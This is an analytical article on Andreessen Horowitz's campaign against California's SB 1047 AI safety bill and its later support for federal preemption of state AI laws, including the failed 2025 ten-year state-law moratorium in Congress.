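# Andreessen Horowitz and state AI law: from opposing SB 1047 to backing federal preemption

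## What is a16z, and why did it fight SB 1047?

Andreessen Horowitz, usually written a16z, is a venture capital firm in Menlo Park, California. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded it in 2009. It raises money from large investors and buys stakes in young technology companies, many of which now build or use artificial intelligence. In 2024 the firm fought SB 1047, a California bill that would have put safety duties on developers of the largest AI models. From early 2025 it asked Congress to bar the states from regulating how developers build such models.

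The firm has a large financial stake in the outcome. In an August 2, 2024 letter to the bill's author, a16z (2024) said it had over $35 billion in committed capital and had invested in "nearly 100 AI development firms". By 2026 it managed $90 billion, according to *Andreessen Horowitz's Rising Influence Over Trump-Era AI Policy* (Birnbaum and Seddiq, 2026).

Four weeks before that letter, the firm's founders set out their politics in *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024). "Little Tech" is their name for startups, as opposed to large technology companies. They called bad government policy the greatest threat to startups and promised to back politicians who support Little Tech and oppose those who do not, whatever their party. The economic argument behind this is regulatory capture, in which a dominant company helps write rules that it can afford to follow but a new rival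 cannot. SB 1047 fits that argument poorly, because its duties fell on the most expensive models and Meta, Google and OpenAI opposed it too. Andreessen sits on Meta's board, according to the Revolving Door Project, a campaign group.

Federal preemption, the subject of the later dispute, means that federal law overrides state law. Congress can replace the states' rules with a national one, so that companies still have a duty but only one version of it. Congress can also forbid the states to act without passing a rule of its own. In that case the duty disappears, and companies are subject only to general laws that the ban doesn't block, such as those on fraud or negligence. In 2024 Congress had passed no safety law for large AI models, so there was no federal law to replace SB 1047.

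### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, published an outline in September 2023 and introduced SB 1047 on February 7, 2024. The Senate passed it 32 to 1 on May 21. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) described the models the bill targeted as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

a16z's letter quotes the July 3 version of the bill, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). That version applied to any "covered model", meaning one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million of computing at market cloud prices. A developer could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one (adjusting it with additional data), if the fine-tuning alone took at least 3 × 10^25 operations.

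Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, build a way to shut it down, and write a safety protocol with specific tests. Before releasing it, the developer had to assess whether it could cause a "critical harm" and put safeguards in place. Critical harms included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that did at least $500 million of damage. The bill banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. It also required annual outside audits from 2028, reports of safety incidents within 72 hours, and protection for whistleblowers. A new state office, the Frontier Model Division, would receive the paperwork.

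Wiener amended the bill heavily on August 15. The Assembly passed it 48 to 16 on August 28, and the Senate agreed 30 to 9 the next day, according to Tech Policy Press' *California Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

### The letters

a16z made its public case in June. Midha (2024), in *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*, speaking as a general partner of the firm, wanted "zero liability at the model layer" and rules aimed only at people who misuse models. Midha also said that developers would have to prove their models could not possibly serve any of the listed hazardous purposes. This was wrong. The bill asked for "reasonable assurance", and Lovely, in *Lies and deception*, a hostile account of the campaign, points out that the text in print at the time expressly ruled out full or practical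 certainty as the standard.

Wiener replied on July 1 to a16z and to Y Combinator, a startup incubator that had made similar claims. In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* (Wiener, 2024), he complained that neither firm had sent a detailed proposal for improving the bill. a16z answered in the August 2 letter, signed by its chief legal officer, Jaikumar Ramaswamy. The letter is better than the June interview, and it was right on several points of drafting.

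a16z's leading claim, that the bill would apply to startups, is its weakest. It called the $100 million threshold largely meaningless because many AI startups, including some in its own portfolio, had raised well over that sum to train models. But the threshold applied to the cost of the computing used to train a single model, not to money raised, and the training also had to exceed 10^26 operations. Wiener wrote in July that no publicly released model had done so. a16z also wrote that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would fall under the law. The category of "derivatives" had no minimum size, but the bill's duties fell on the "developer", which it defined as someone whose training or fine-tuning of a model exceeded the thresholds.

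### Counting the wrong operations

To argue that the bill's reach would spread, a16z quoted the fine-tuning clause and stated that at least three existing models already exceeded its threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. A footnote lists Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and, by estimate, OpenAI's GPT-4. But the figures, from the research group Epoch AI, measure the computing used to train each model, while the clause concerns the computing used to fine-tune a model that is already covered. If Wiener was right that no released model had reached 10^26 operations, none was covered and the correct count was zero. The firm's forecast that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year rests on the same mistake.

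If a startup adapts Llama 3.1, an open model whose weights anyone can download, the fine-tuning clause does not apply, because Llama 3.1 was not a covered model (a16z listed it only against the lower figure). Suppose instead that the startup uses 10^24 operations to fine-tune an open model that took 2 × 10^26 operations to train and cost enough to be covered. The bill's paired thresholds ($100 million and 10^26 operations) imply that this fine-tuning would cost about $1 million. Because it uses only one-thirtieth of the operations in the fine-tuning threshold, the result is a derivative, and the startup has no obligations to the state. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) also classed such copies as derivatives in July. To become a "developer", the startup would have to spend thirty times as much, roughly $30 million.

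The July text did leave a gap by setting no minimum cost for fine-tuning, though a16z's count of models did not identify it. If computing prices had fallen by more than two-thirds, a company spending under $10 million could have crossed the threshold, and from 2027 the Frontier Model Division could have changed that threshold. The August amendments closed the gap with a $10 million floor. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which Calvin wrote for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the bill's sponsors, says that no agency could change that floor. Under the amendments, a company would also count only its own fine-tuning, not earlier users' fine-tuning of the same model.

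In the June version of the argument, Midha was wrong about something different, the effect of better algorithms. Midha said they would let developers match a 10^26 model with far fewer operations, so the threshold would cover many more models. But developers who need fewer operations are less likely to cross a threshold measured in operations. Cheaper computing would push more models past 10^26, though the $100 million minimum would then exclude many of them.

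### Perjury, penalties, shutdown and open source

The July text required a senior officer to certify compliance every year under penalty of perjury, and to describe the harms a model might reasonably cause. Wiener answered that perjury means knowingly lying, so a wrong prediction is not a crime. a16z conceded most of this but still objected that officers would have to swear to guesses about the size of unlikely risks, and that lawyers would tell them to list every danger they could think of, which would make the certificates useless. That is a fair criticism of the drafting, but it is much narrower than the June warning that founders would risk jail over what other people did with their models. The August amendments replaced the certificate with an ordinary statement to the Attorney General and removed the perjury penalty.

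On civil liability, the July text is closer to a16z's account than to Wiener's. Wiener had written that the Attorney General could sue only if a developer neglected its safety duties and a catastrophe then followed, but the bill did not limit fines in this way. Any violation from 2026 on could bring a fine of up to 10 percent of the model's computing cost, rising to as much as 30 percent for later violations. For a model at the $100 million threshold, the maximum fines would be $10 million and then $30 million. Only orders to shut down or delete a model required actual harm or an imminent threat, a condition a16z left out when it warned of such orders. The final text, which the document archive AGORA reproduces as *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), applied the same condition to fines.

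Wiener said the bill's shutdown duty covered only models in the developer's control. a16z correctly replied that the definition of "full shutdown" mentioned control for derivatives but not for covered models. However, it overlooked another definition, under which an unmodified copy of a covered model is itself a derivative, so the duty probably already excluded a downloaded copy on a stranger's computer. The August text settled the question by applying "controlled by a developer" to covered models as well. The amendments did not address a16z's separate worry that hackers could exploit a shutdown mechanism.

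On open source, Wiener pointed to a new advisory committee and a board seat for the open-source community. a16z answered that neither protected open-source developers, and that the committee's guidelines might give courts another standard to hold them to. The final text did not include the committee. The $10 million floor helped people who adapt open models more than anything in the July version did.

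The amendments addressed other complaints in the letter. They replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care", a familiar standard in negligence law, and exempted safety documents sent to the Attorney General from public-records requests. They also moved the start of outside audits from 2028 to 2026, a change unfavorable to a16z. Wiener had also said that the bill applied only to companies doing business in California. a16z correctly pointed out that the text contained no such condition, and the definition of "developer" still lacked one in the final version. This was one basis for a16z's argument that the bill was unconstitutional.

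a16z's central objection was that SB 1047 imposed duties on developers before release, which the firm said had almost no precedent. It argued that American law regulates technology when a company offers a product to consumers, and that building a weapon of mass destruction or mounting a large cyberattack is already a crime. No redrafting could have met this objection, because the bill consisted mainly of pre-release duties. The letter urged Wiener to reconsider the perjury clause and offered further talks, but it proposed no replacement text.

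### The campaign and the veto

The letter was one part of a wider effort. The podcast *California's Senate Bill 1047* (Midha and Harris, 2024) called the bill "the tip of the iceberg" among more than 600 AI bills across the country, and the June interview urged Californians to phone their Assembly members. Lovely reports that the firm hired one of Newsom's closest advisers as a lobbyist. *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort*, a news report reposted by the blog meetrajeshwar (2024), likewise says that the bill's opponents hired prominent lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to the governor.

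State lobbying records provide limited evidence of lobbying on AI bills. They show that a16z's head of investor relations registered as a California lobbyist for the first time in 2023, according to Fortune (2023). But the firm was then seeking money from the state's pension funds, and had raised $400 million from one of them, so the registration doesn't prove that it lobbied on AI. The filings also don't necessarily show what a company spent on a given bill. Google's report for the third quarter of 2024 listed more than 30 bills with no breakdown, according to LAist.

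a16z also had plenty of company. More than 150 organizations and individuals weighed in against the bill, and opponents outnumbered supporters by more than three to one, Pluribus News' *AI advocacy signals new tech industry lobbying chapter in California* reported. Nancy Pelosi, the former speaker of the US House, came out against it. So did the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, in an article that, Lovely notes, did not disclose a16z's investment in Li's company. Fortune (2024) later wrote of a "winning crusade" by the a16z partner Martin Casado and other investors. The crusade did end in a veto, but with so many opponents pulling the same way, that is weak evidence of who moved the governor.

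The veto message does not mention a16z, and its reasons only partly overlap with the firm's. Newsom (2024) objected that the bill regulated models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings or with sensitive data. a16z also wanted the law to focus on how models are used. But while a16z had complained that the bill's threshold would cover too many models, Newsom worried that it might miss dangerous ones. He wrote that smaller, specialized systems could prove as dangerous as large ones, and that the bill would give the public a false sense of security. Newsom also rejected the idea that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

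## What does a16z want Congress to take from the states, and what would it leave them?

a16z's case against SB 1047 was mostly about what an AI law should cover. Four months after the veto, the firm began to argue about who should write it. It wants Congress to control the rules on how companies build models, and would leave the states to punish people and companies that use AI to do harm.

Within eight days in early 2025, a16z went from giving state legislatures and Congress the same advice to dividing the work between them. In late January, Perault (2025), in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, restated the older view. Matt Perault, a16z's head of AI policy, argued that the law punishes someone who attacks a person with a hammer and doesn't tell companies how to make hammers. On February 4, Perault (2025), in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership*, proposed separate roles. Congress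 would write any law on the "design, construction, and performance" of models and take the lead on liability for content and intellectual property. States would enforce their existing laws on consumer protection, crime, civil rights and antitrust. Perault also described an option from a House task force report, a moratorium on state regulation while researchers gathered evidence, and listed only its advantages.

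In March the firm took the idea to the White House. Ramaswamy, McCune and Perault (2025), in *a16z's Recommendations for the National AI Action Plan*, wrote that the federal government, "not individual states", must lead in regulating a national AI market. They also urged policymakers to regulate harms rather than model development. Under both proposals, the federal government would take over authority for model development from the states but use it sparingly.

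Since then the firm has offered the states more. In November 2025, on a16z's podcast episode *Who Regulates AI?*, Perault said the firm had supported the moratorium. In December, a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation* proposed that federal law expressly protect the states' power to regulate harmful uses and to hear tort claims (civil suits for injury). It also suggested that states might take the lead on insurance and education. The firm's most recent position comes from a 2026 podcast, a16z's *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, where Perault said its view was "not exactly in line with the moratorium" because a state should be free to pass a fraud law aimed specifically at AI. Collin McCune, who runs the firm's government affairs, still called the moratorium the right thing to do. Over the same period, a16z has not offered to return any control over model development.

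### Where the line falls

Under a16z's division, a state clearly could not require developers to test models for dangerous abilities. New York's RAISE Act, which the legislature passed in 2025, made certain developers write a safety protocol, describe their tests and put safeguards in place. a16z would let only Congress impose such duties, however sensible they were.

a16z would let a state punish people who share intimate deepfakes without consent, but not require developers to build image models that refuse to produce them. The first law regulates use, and Perault's January post gives this kind of conduct as an example of what the law should target. The second addresses the same harm but regulates how the models are designed.

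Hiring discrimination is a harder case. a16z says civil rights law should apply to a company whose AI tool discriminates against job applicants, but it objects to Colorado's SB 205 and a 2025 California bill, AB 1018, which were meant to catch discrimination earlier. AB 1018 would have required developers to evaluate whether their systems were likely to disadvantage some groups, and to submit to outside audits. Colorado's law also imposes procedures on companies that deploy AI systems, and an employer's duty to check its own hiring software is a rule about use in any ordinary sense. So a16z also distinguishes between punishing harm and requiring precautions against it. Perault comes close to saying this in the 2026 podcast, where he dismisses audits and impact assessments as "paperwork proposals".

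The line is also hard to draw for chatbots. The firm accepts a New York proposal to impose liability when a chatbot poses as a licensed professional. But a company that builds a chatbot and offers it directly to the public would probably comply by changing how the model behaves, which is a change of design. Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas who supports the firm's division, conceded on the a16z podcast that fine-tuning and the mixing of open models make the division less clear. He said, by analogy, that California may set speed limits but shouldn't redesign everyone's engine. But for decades California set its own emission standards for cars, with permission from Congress, and those standards affected engines.

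The largest gap in a16z's proposed preemption is tort law. Its roadmap would let a state court find a developer negligent for releasing a model without adequate testing. Other developers would then test more, so the ruling would set a standard for development. a16z softens this by asking judges to give weight to good-faith safeguards that match best practice for a company's industry and size. Even so, this is far from the "zero liability at the model layer" that Midha wanted in June 2024.

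### The constitutional argument

a16z also argues that the Constitution already forbids many state laws on AI development, whether or not Congress acts. The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have inferred that a state may not interfere too much with that commerce even where Congress has passed nothing, and this inference is the dormant Commerce Clause.

Courts apply the dormant Commerce Clause in three ways, as the appellate lawyer Paul Mezzina explains in a16z's *The Dormant Commerce Clause, Explained*. They strike down laws that discriminate against other states, such as New Jersey's ban on out-of-state garbage. They may also strike down a law that governs conduct in another state. Third, under a test from the 1970 Supreme Court case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, they strike down a law if its burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive" in relation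 to its local benefits. Mezzina's example is Iowa's ban on the 65-foot truck trailers that were standard in neighboring states. Truckers had to drive around Iowa or move their loads into smaller trucks. Iowa claimed that the ban made its roads safer, but a court struck it down because the longer trailers were no more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed.

State AI laws rarely discriminate against out-of-state companies, so Perault and Ramaswamy (2025), in *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, rely mainly on the *Pike* test, which weighs a law's burden on interstate commerce against its local benefits. They count as burdens the safety protocols, tests, disclosures and audits that developers across the country would have to pay for. They see very little benefit, arguing that a malicious developer could complete every procedure and still release something harmful, and that smaller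 companies might neglect routine safety problems while they study catastrophic ones.

Perault and Ramaswamy also have to deal with *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*. In that 2023 case, the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from cruelly confined pigs, including pigs raised in other states. Farmers could change all their operations, keep a separate supply for California, or stop selling there, and they could pass some of the cost on to customers. Perault and Ramaswamy argue that AI developers often have none of these choices. A developer can't write a safety protocol that covers only New York's risks, and someone who publishes an open model can't stop New Yorkers from running it. Because the leading chatbots have free versions, there is often no price to raise. Ramaswamy added on the November podcast that training takes months and costs too much to repeat for each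 state, so one state's rule on training in effect applies in every state.

In its 2024 letter to Wiener, a16z had used the same test and the same two cases against SB 1047 alone, calling the bill's burdens "tremendous" and its benefits to California "essentially nil". It also complained that the bill required no connection to California, which an amendment could have fixed. The 2025 argument is much broader. The RAISE Act did require a connection to New York, but Perault and Ramaswamy object that another company might deploy an out-of-state developer's model there and expose that developer to liability. If developers can't split a model by state or keep it out of one, the same reasoning applies to any state law on model development.

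That reasoning is strongest for open models. Allon Kedem, another lawyer on the panel, pointed out that a company that runs its model on its own servers can block users by location. Mezzina recalled that when CNN challenged a California law requiring captions on web videos, the state replied that CNN could detect Californian viewers and caption the videos only for them. Perault and Ramaswamy correctly say that users can easily evade such blocks, but a developer that can try to keep New Yorkers out is in a much better position than one that can't.

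*Ross* also makes it harder to challenge a state law over its effects in other states. Mezzina reads the decision to mean that a law does not fail merely because it has practical effects elsewhere, though a law that directly regulates conduct in another state remains vulnerable. Kedem added that courts may read a law with no stated geographic limit as covering only sales or use within the state, which would weaken the objection to AB 1018 and Colorado's law. But according to Mezzina, only four justices accepted that producers' freedom to change their methods removes the burden, and five disagreed, though lower courts may still have to follow the four. Six justices wanted to keep the *Pike* test. a16z therefore has an arguable case, and the outcome would depend on the particular law and the evidence.

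The evidence is thin. Perault and Ramaswamy state that the RAISE Act has no provision that strengthens protection against unsafe AI. But they also quote its duty to install safeguards against "unreasonable risk of critical harm", and complain that the act could block the release of a model that creates such a risk. A ban on releasing dangerous models may be unwise, but it does more than require paperwork. Their one cost estimate for a state AI law, possibly hundreds of millions of dollars a year for AB 1018, concerns California's local agencies, so it is not evidence of costs in other states. Their evidence for the effect on small firms is a study of Europe's privacy law, which found that small companies' profits fell by 12 percent after the law and large companies' by less than 5 percent.

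By April 2026 the firm had published *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), which said that judges have almost no data on either side of the *Pike* balance. It proposed that states attach cost and benefit estimates to AI bills and review the laws every six to twelve months after enactment. It also proposed that the White House's regulatory review office analyze state laws that federal officials consider burdensome. It acknowledged that better data might save some laws and defeat others. These proposals are reasonable, but they undercut the September paper, which had already concluded that the costs of many such bills "far outweigh local benefits". Courts may have to rule before better data exists, because Elon Musk's company xAI sued in April 2026 to overturn Colorado's law, partly on dormant Commerce Clause grounds.

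Even if a16z's reading of the doctrine is right, *Pike* requires a court to weigh each law separately, so a modest disclosure rule could survive even if a heavy testing requirement did not. The firm therefore needs Congress to remove the whole subject from the states.

### What Congress would put in its place

Congress could do that without writing any safety rules of its own. In a16z's *Preemption, Explained*, Perault asked whether a federal transparency law was necessary to displace state ones, and Kedem answered, "Not necessarily." Congress only needs to pass some law, and it should state clearly what that law displaces.

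The December roadmap does propose federal rules. For developers of base models (the general models on which others build products), it suggests that lawmakers consider requiring five disclosures:

- who built the model;
- when it came out and what period its training data covers;
- its intended uses, and the kinds of input and output it supports;
- the languages it supports;
- its terms of service or license.

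Less powerful models would be exempt, and no company would have to reveal trade secrets or model weights. A developer could probably answer all five questions from an ordinary product page, and none of them covers whether the model is dangerous. The roadmap doesn't call for developers to adopt any of SB 1047's tests, safeguards, shutdown controls, audits or incident reports. It suggests that a federal office test for some of the same dangers, including help with biological weapons and the ability to evade human control, but it doesn't say that developers must submit their models or act on the results. The exemption for less powerful models would also need a threshold. a16z called SB 1047's thresholds arbitrary in 2024, but the roadmap doesn't suggest a better one.

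The roadmap is more demanding about children. Companies would need parental consent before letting anyone under 13 use an AI service. For users they know are 13 to 17, they would have to offer parental controls, make clear that the system is not human, and have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Some of these duties would affect how a product behaves, but they do not replace the safety duties that states could no longer impose.

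Perault liked the White House's 2026 proposals to Congress partly because they contained few rules on AI development. In *The Federal AI Policy Framework*, the blogger thezvi called the White House's four-page outline an improvement and welcomed some of its proposals, but judged in the title that it still offered "almost nothing".

### Would fifty sets of rules hurt startups?

a16z's practical case for a single national rule is the cost of a patchwork. A large company can assign lawyers and engineers to each new state law, Perault argued in February 2025, while a startup may have no lawyer at all and must take engineers off its product. In the a16z podcast Perault said that one of the firm's portfolio companies had not even been following a state bill that would have put it out of business. He did not name the company or the bill, so nobody can check the example, but it is easy to believe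 that a ten-person company misses things.

Preemption limited to model development would remove only a small part of the patchwork of state AI laws. By March 2026 lawmakers in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI bills, according to Ramaswamy and Perault, but most such bills fail. The R Street Institute, a think tank sympathetic to the constitutional argument, counted over 1,200 proposals in 2025 and more than 180 that passed. Frazier thought the vast majority of that year's bills were narrow and dealt with local concerns. Those are the laws a16z says it would leave alone, so a startup would still have to keep track of them.

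State laws can also differ without conflicting. A company can obey two states at once unless one requires what the other forbids, and often it can do so by following the stricter rule everywhere. California's SB 53, a 2025 disclosure law for model developers, and the RAISE Act ask for different documents, but nothing in the firm's description of them suggests that obeying one would break the other. Ramaswamy's point about training costs also suggests that companies would follow the strictest rule. If nobody can afford to train a separate model for each state, companies will train one that satisfies the strictest, and the country will have a single standard in practice. The complaint then becomes that California or New York has set that standard for everyone, which is a serious objection to state power and a better one than the patchwork. Frazier argues that people in Texas must live with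 California's choices and can't vote on them.

Frontier safety laws also exempt most startups. The RAISE Act's threshold, like SB 1047's $100 million, depends on the cost of training a model, and a company too small to employ a lawyer is very unlikely to reach either. The firm replied in 2024 that even well-funded AI startups spend most of their money on computing and have little left for lawyers. That may be true, but a safety protocol costs little compared with a training run of that size. The startup argument works better against AB 1018 and Colorado's law, which apply based on the decisions a system helps make, regardless of its training cost.

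Exemptions can also shrink over time as computing gets cheaper. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this objection in October 2026 to a draft federal bill with a threshold of 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's. He wrote that the draft would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, in a post that 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reproduces. Lawmakers can address this by raising the threshold or by adding a minimum cost, as SB 1047 did. The problem doesn't depend on which government writes the rule, since this bill was federal.

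The patchwork argument supports a single national rule, whether strict or lenient. Congress could end the patchwork by enacting SB 1047 nationally, but a16z would oppose that because it separately believes governments should not regulate AI development.

Wiener accuses the industry of asking for federal rules and then blocking them. Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, made a related complaint about OpenAI, whose chief strategist described the state-by-state route as "reverse federalism" while its president helped fund a super PAC seeking to preempt the states. a16z comes closest to answering the charge at the end of its roadmap, where it calls on Congress to act now and warns that inaction will leave AI markets more concentrated. The firm has also published nine areas for legislation, so it can fairly say that it wants a federal law. But Wiener's charge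 still has force on model development. In the 2026 podcast, Perault and McCune opposed federal licensing of developers. Perault also objected to voluntary certification that would give a company some protection from lawsuits, arguing that large companies would find it easier to qualify.

McCune said the firm wanted only what most other major industries have, a federal framework alongside state ones, and gave financial services as an example. But the federal regulators he named include the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which licenses national banks and sends examiners to inspect them.

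## How did the ten-year moratorium fail, and what became of preemption afterwards?

Congress has not enacted the division of power that a16z proposes. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from a budget bill. Narrower proposals followed, but none had become law by December 2026.

### From a "learning period" to a ten-year ban

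The idea of a moratorium is older than a16z's public case for preemption. In May 2024, while SB 1047 was moving through the California legislature, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute proposed a "learning period" during which both the federal government and the states would hold back from regulating AI. His moratorium would have blocked any new general AI regulator, new licensing schemes and open-ended liability for algorithms. States could still have regulated some of the areas they traditionally oversee, such as education, insurance and law enforcement. One of his models was the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998, which limited state and local taxes on the internet.

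A bipartisan House task force on AI raised preemption again in December 2024, this time paired with a strong federal standard, according to Jason Van Beek in Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. Van Beek lobbied against the moratorium for the Future of Life Institute, an AI safety nonprofit. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who co-chaired the task force, seemed to agree that the two belonged together. "We can't preempt something with nothing," he told a conference in February 2025.

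Three months later House Republicans tried to do that, and Obernolte defended them. On May 11 the Energy and Commerce Committee proposed a moratorium as part of the budget reconciliation bill, which needed only a simple majority in the Senate. According to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*, Obernolte argued at a hearing that state legislators grow attached to their own frameworks and then obstruct federal ones, as he said they had done with privacy law. On this view Congress had to stop the states first and write its own law afterward. But a ten-year ban would have removed the threat of stricter state laws, which gives companies their strongest reason to accept a federal one.

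### What the text covered

The committee's version barred states from enforcing any law "regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems, or automated decision systems", as quoted in Tech Policy Press' *(AI Moratorium) Artificial Intelligence and Information Technology Modernization Initiative* (2025). Before the House passed the bill 215 to 214 on May 22, its drafters exempted laws that carry criminal penalties. They also limited the ban to models and systems "entered into interstate commerce", as quoted in Proskauer's *Big Beautiful Bill Leaves AI Regulation to States and Localities for Now* (2025). That limit would exclude few commercial products.

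This was much more than a16z had requested. Its March 2025 submission to the White House asked for a federal law that "preempts state-specific restrictions on model development". The House text also covered much of AI's use. *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* (Frazier and Thierer, 2025) sets out the definitions. An AI system was "any data system, hardware, tool, or utility" that runs even partly on AI. An automated decision system was any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analysis that produces a score, classification or recommendation and materially influences a human decision. This would include a program that ranks job applicants, even if it used only simple statistics.

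In *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025), Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, listed state and local laws that the moratorium would have blocked. They included Utah's requirement that certain businesses tell customers when they are dealing with generative AI, and bans on rent-setting algorithms in Colorado and three cities. Maryland would have lost its rules on the AI systems that its own agencies buy. Residents of seventeen states would have lost at least part of their right to opt out of automated profiling. Cantwell opposed the moratorium, and she marked some examples as uncertain, but the moratorium's definitions support most of the list. A state could still have prosecuted someone for distributing a sexually explicit deepfake, because the moratorium exempted criminal penalties, but the victim might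 have lost the right to sue under a law written for such images.

Supporters replied that general laws would survive. A state could still apply its consumer protection law to an AI company if it treated comparable products without AI the same way. Frazier and Thierer advised states to draft their laws accordingly, and suggested that a legislature worried about biased lending could strengthen the law for all automated decision-making systems instead of AI alone. That advice looks wrong under the definitions they had just quoted, because the moratorium also covered laws on automated decision systems. The legislature would probably have needed a law that covered lenders however they made their decisions.

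The two sides also disagreed about precedent. Obsolete wrote that Congress had almost never overridden state law without replacing it with a federal rule. In reply, Frazier and Thierer cited the 1998 internet tax law and the 1978 deregulation of airlines, when Congress stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services. These examples show that Congress can override state law without replacing it. But those laws removed taxes and economic controls, and federal safety rules for aircraft stayed in force, so neither is much of a precedent for suspending most state law about a whole technology, including its safety.

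### The broadband money

Putting the moratorium in a budget bill created a procedural problem in the Senate. Under the Byrd Rule, senators can strike a provision from a reconciliation bill if it has no effect on federal spending or revenue, or if that effect is merely incidental to another purpose. Keeping the provision then takes 60 votes. A ban on state laws does not by itself spend anything, and the House had connected it only loosely to the budget by placing it alongside $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems.

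On June 5, Ted Cruz of Texas, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, released a version that made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband money. An existing $42.5 billion program, BEAD, pays states to extend internet access to places without it. Under Cruz's version, a state that took a share of $500 million in new BEAD money would have to suspend its AI laws. On June 21 the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, found that this satisfied the Byrd Rule. Van Beek, who had spent two decades as a senior Senate aide, told Obsolete that he was shocked.

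The dispute then moved to the older $42.5 billion. Opponents warned that the wording might let the Commerce Department withdraw money it had already promised to states that regulated AI, even if they took none of the new funds. The parliamentarian reopened the question on June 26, and Cruz's side revised the text so that a state would risk its share of the old money only if it accepted some of the new. Accepting the new money was still a poor bargain for most states. If Congress had divided both sums equally among the fifty states, each would have gained $10 million and put $850 million at risk.

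The revision also made the moratorium less effective against the patchwork of state laws, because a state that valued its AI laws could keep them by refusing the new money. Obsolete pointed out that Republican states had more reason to accept, since they had smaller budgets and more rural residents. Montana and New York expected similar amounts from BEAD, but Montana's came to 22 percent of its state budget and New York's to 0.3 percent. California and New York, where a16z had fought bills on model development, could most easily have refused the money. The moratorium might therefore have paused regulation only in states that were doing little of it, leaving the laws that worried developers most in place.

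### The deal and the vote

Republicans could lose only three of their senators' votes, and at least four had voiced doubts by June 25, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws* (2025). Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee and Josh Hawley of Missouri had promised to strip out the provision. Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to keep innovating, while Ron Johnson of Wisconsin's only concern was that ten years "might be a little long". Outside the Senate, 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general and legislators from all 50 states opposed the plan, according to Inside Privacy, a law firm's blog.

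Blackburn's main concern was a Tennessee law that protects musicians against AI copies of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the pause to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material, and people's names, images and voices. But even a law on one of these subjects could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Critics quoted in the Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment* argued that companies could use this vague standard to challenge nearly any state law in court. They had a point, because a law that makes a platform remove fake images of children burdens the platform on purpose, and judges would have had to decide case by case how much burden was too much.

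Blackburn abandoned the agreement within a day (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). She said in a statement that states should stay free to act until Congress passed privacy and child safety laws that overrode theirs (reproduced in Hendrix, 2025, *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*). She had said much the same at a Senate hearing in May. She objected to a ban without federal protections behind it, and the compromise had offered exemptions but no such protections.

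Blackburn then joined Cantwell in an amendment to delete the moratorium. The Senate adopted the amendment at 4:24 a.m. on July 1, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting no, according to the floor log in the Senate Press Gallery's *Tuesday, July 1, 2025* (2025).

The 99–1 count greatly overstates the opposition to the moratorium, because even Cruz voted to delete it. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* quotes Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a libertarian group that supported the moratorium, who described the vote as a maneuver by Republican leaders. After Blackburn's deal collapsed, he said, they wanted a unanimous result to reunite the party before the vote on the whole budget bill and to signal that this was not the real count. Chilson called the true contest very close. Cruz told the Senate that the compromise could have "passed easily" if Blackburn had stayed with it, Sentinel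 Colorado reported.

Both men had reason to make the defeat look narrow, but the arithmetic supports them. If every Democrat voted to strike the moratorium, only four Republicans had to join them, and few more than four had publicly objected. Leaders also could not easily risk a fight over it. The budget bill passed less than eight hours later only because Vice President JD Vance broke a 50–50 tie, and in the House, Marjorie Taylor Greene had said she would vote against the bill if it returned with the moratorium. The vote showed that a ban without federal rules could not pass that Congress, but it is weak evidence of how the same senators would have voted on preemption combined with a federal law.

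### How much of this was a16z's doing?

a16z certainly supported the moratorium. Perault said so on the firm's own podcast in November 2025, and McCune was still defending it in 2026. At the time, Bloomberg Government called the ban a "top priority" for large companies such as Meta and for venture capital firms such as a16z, though it attributed that description to no one. It also reported that Marc Andreessen shared posts in favor of the provision on June 25, six days before the vote. Sharing other people's posts is public support, but it reveals nothing about who drafted the text or who asked for it.

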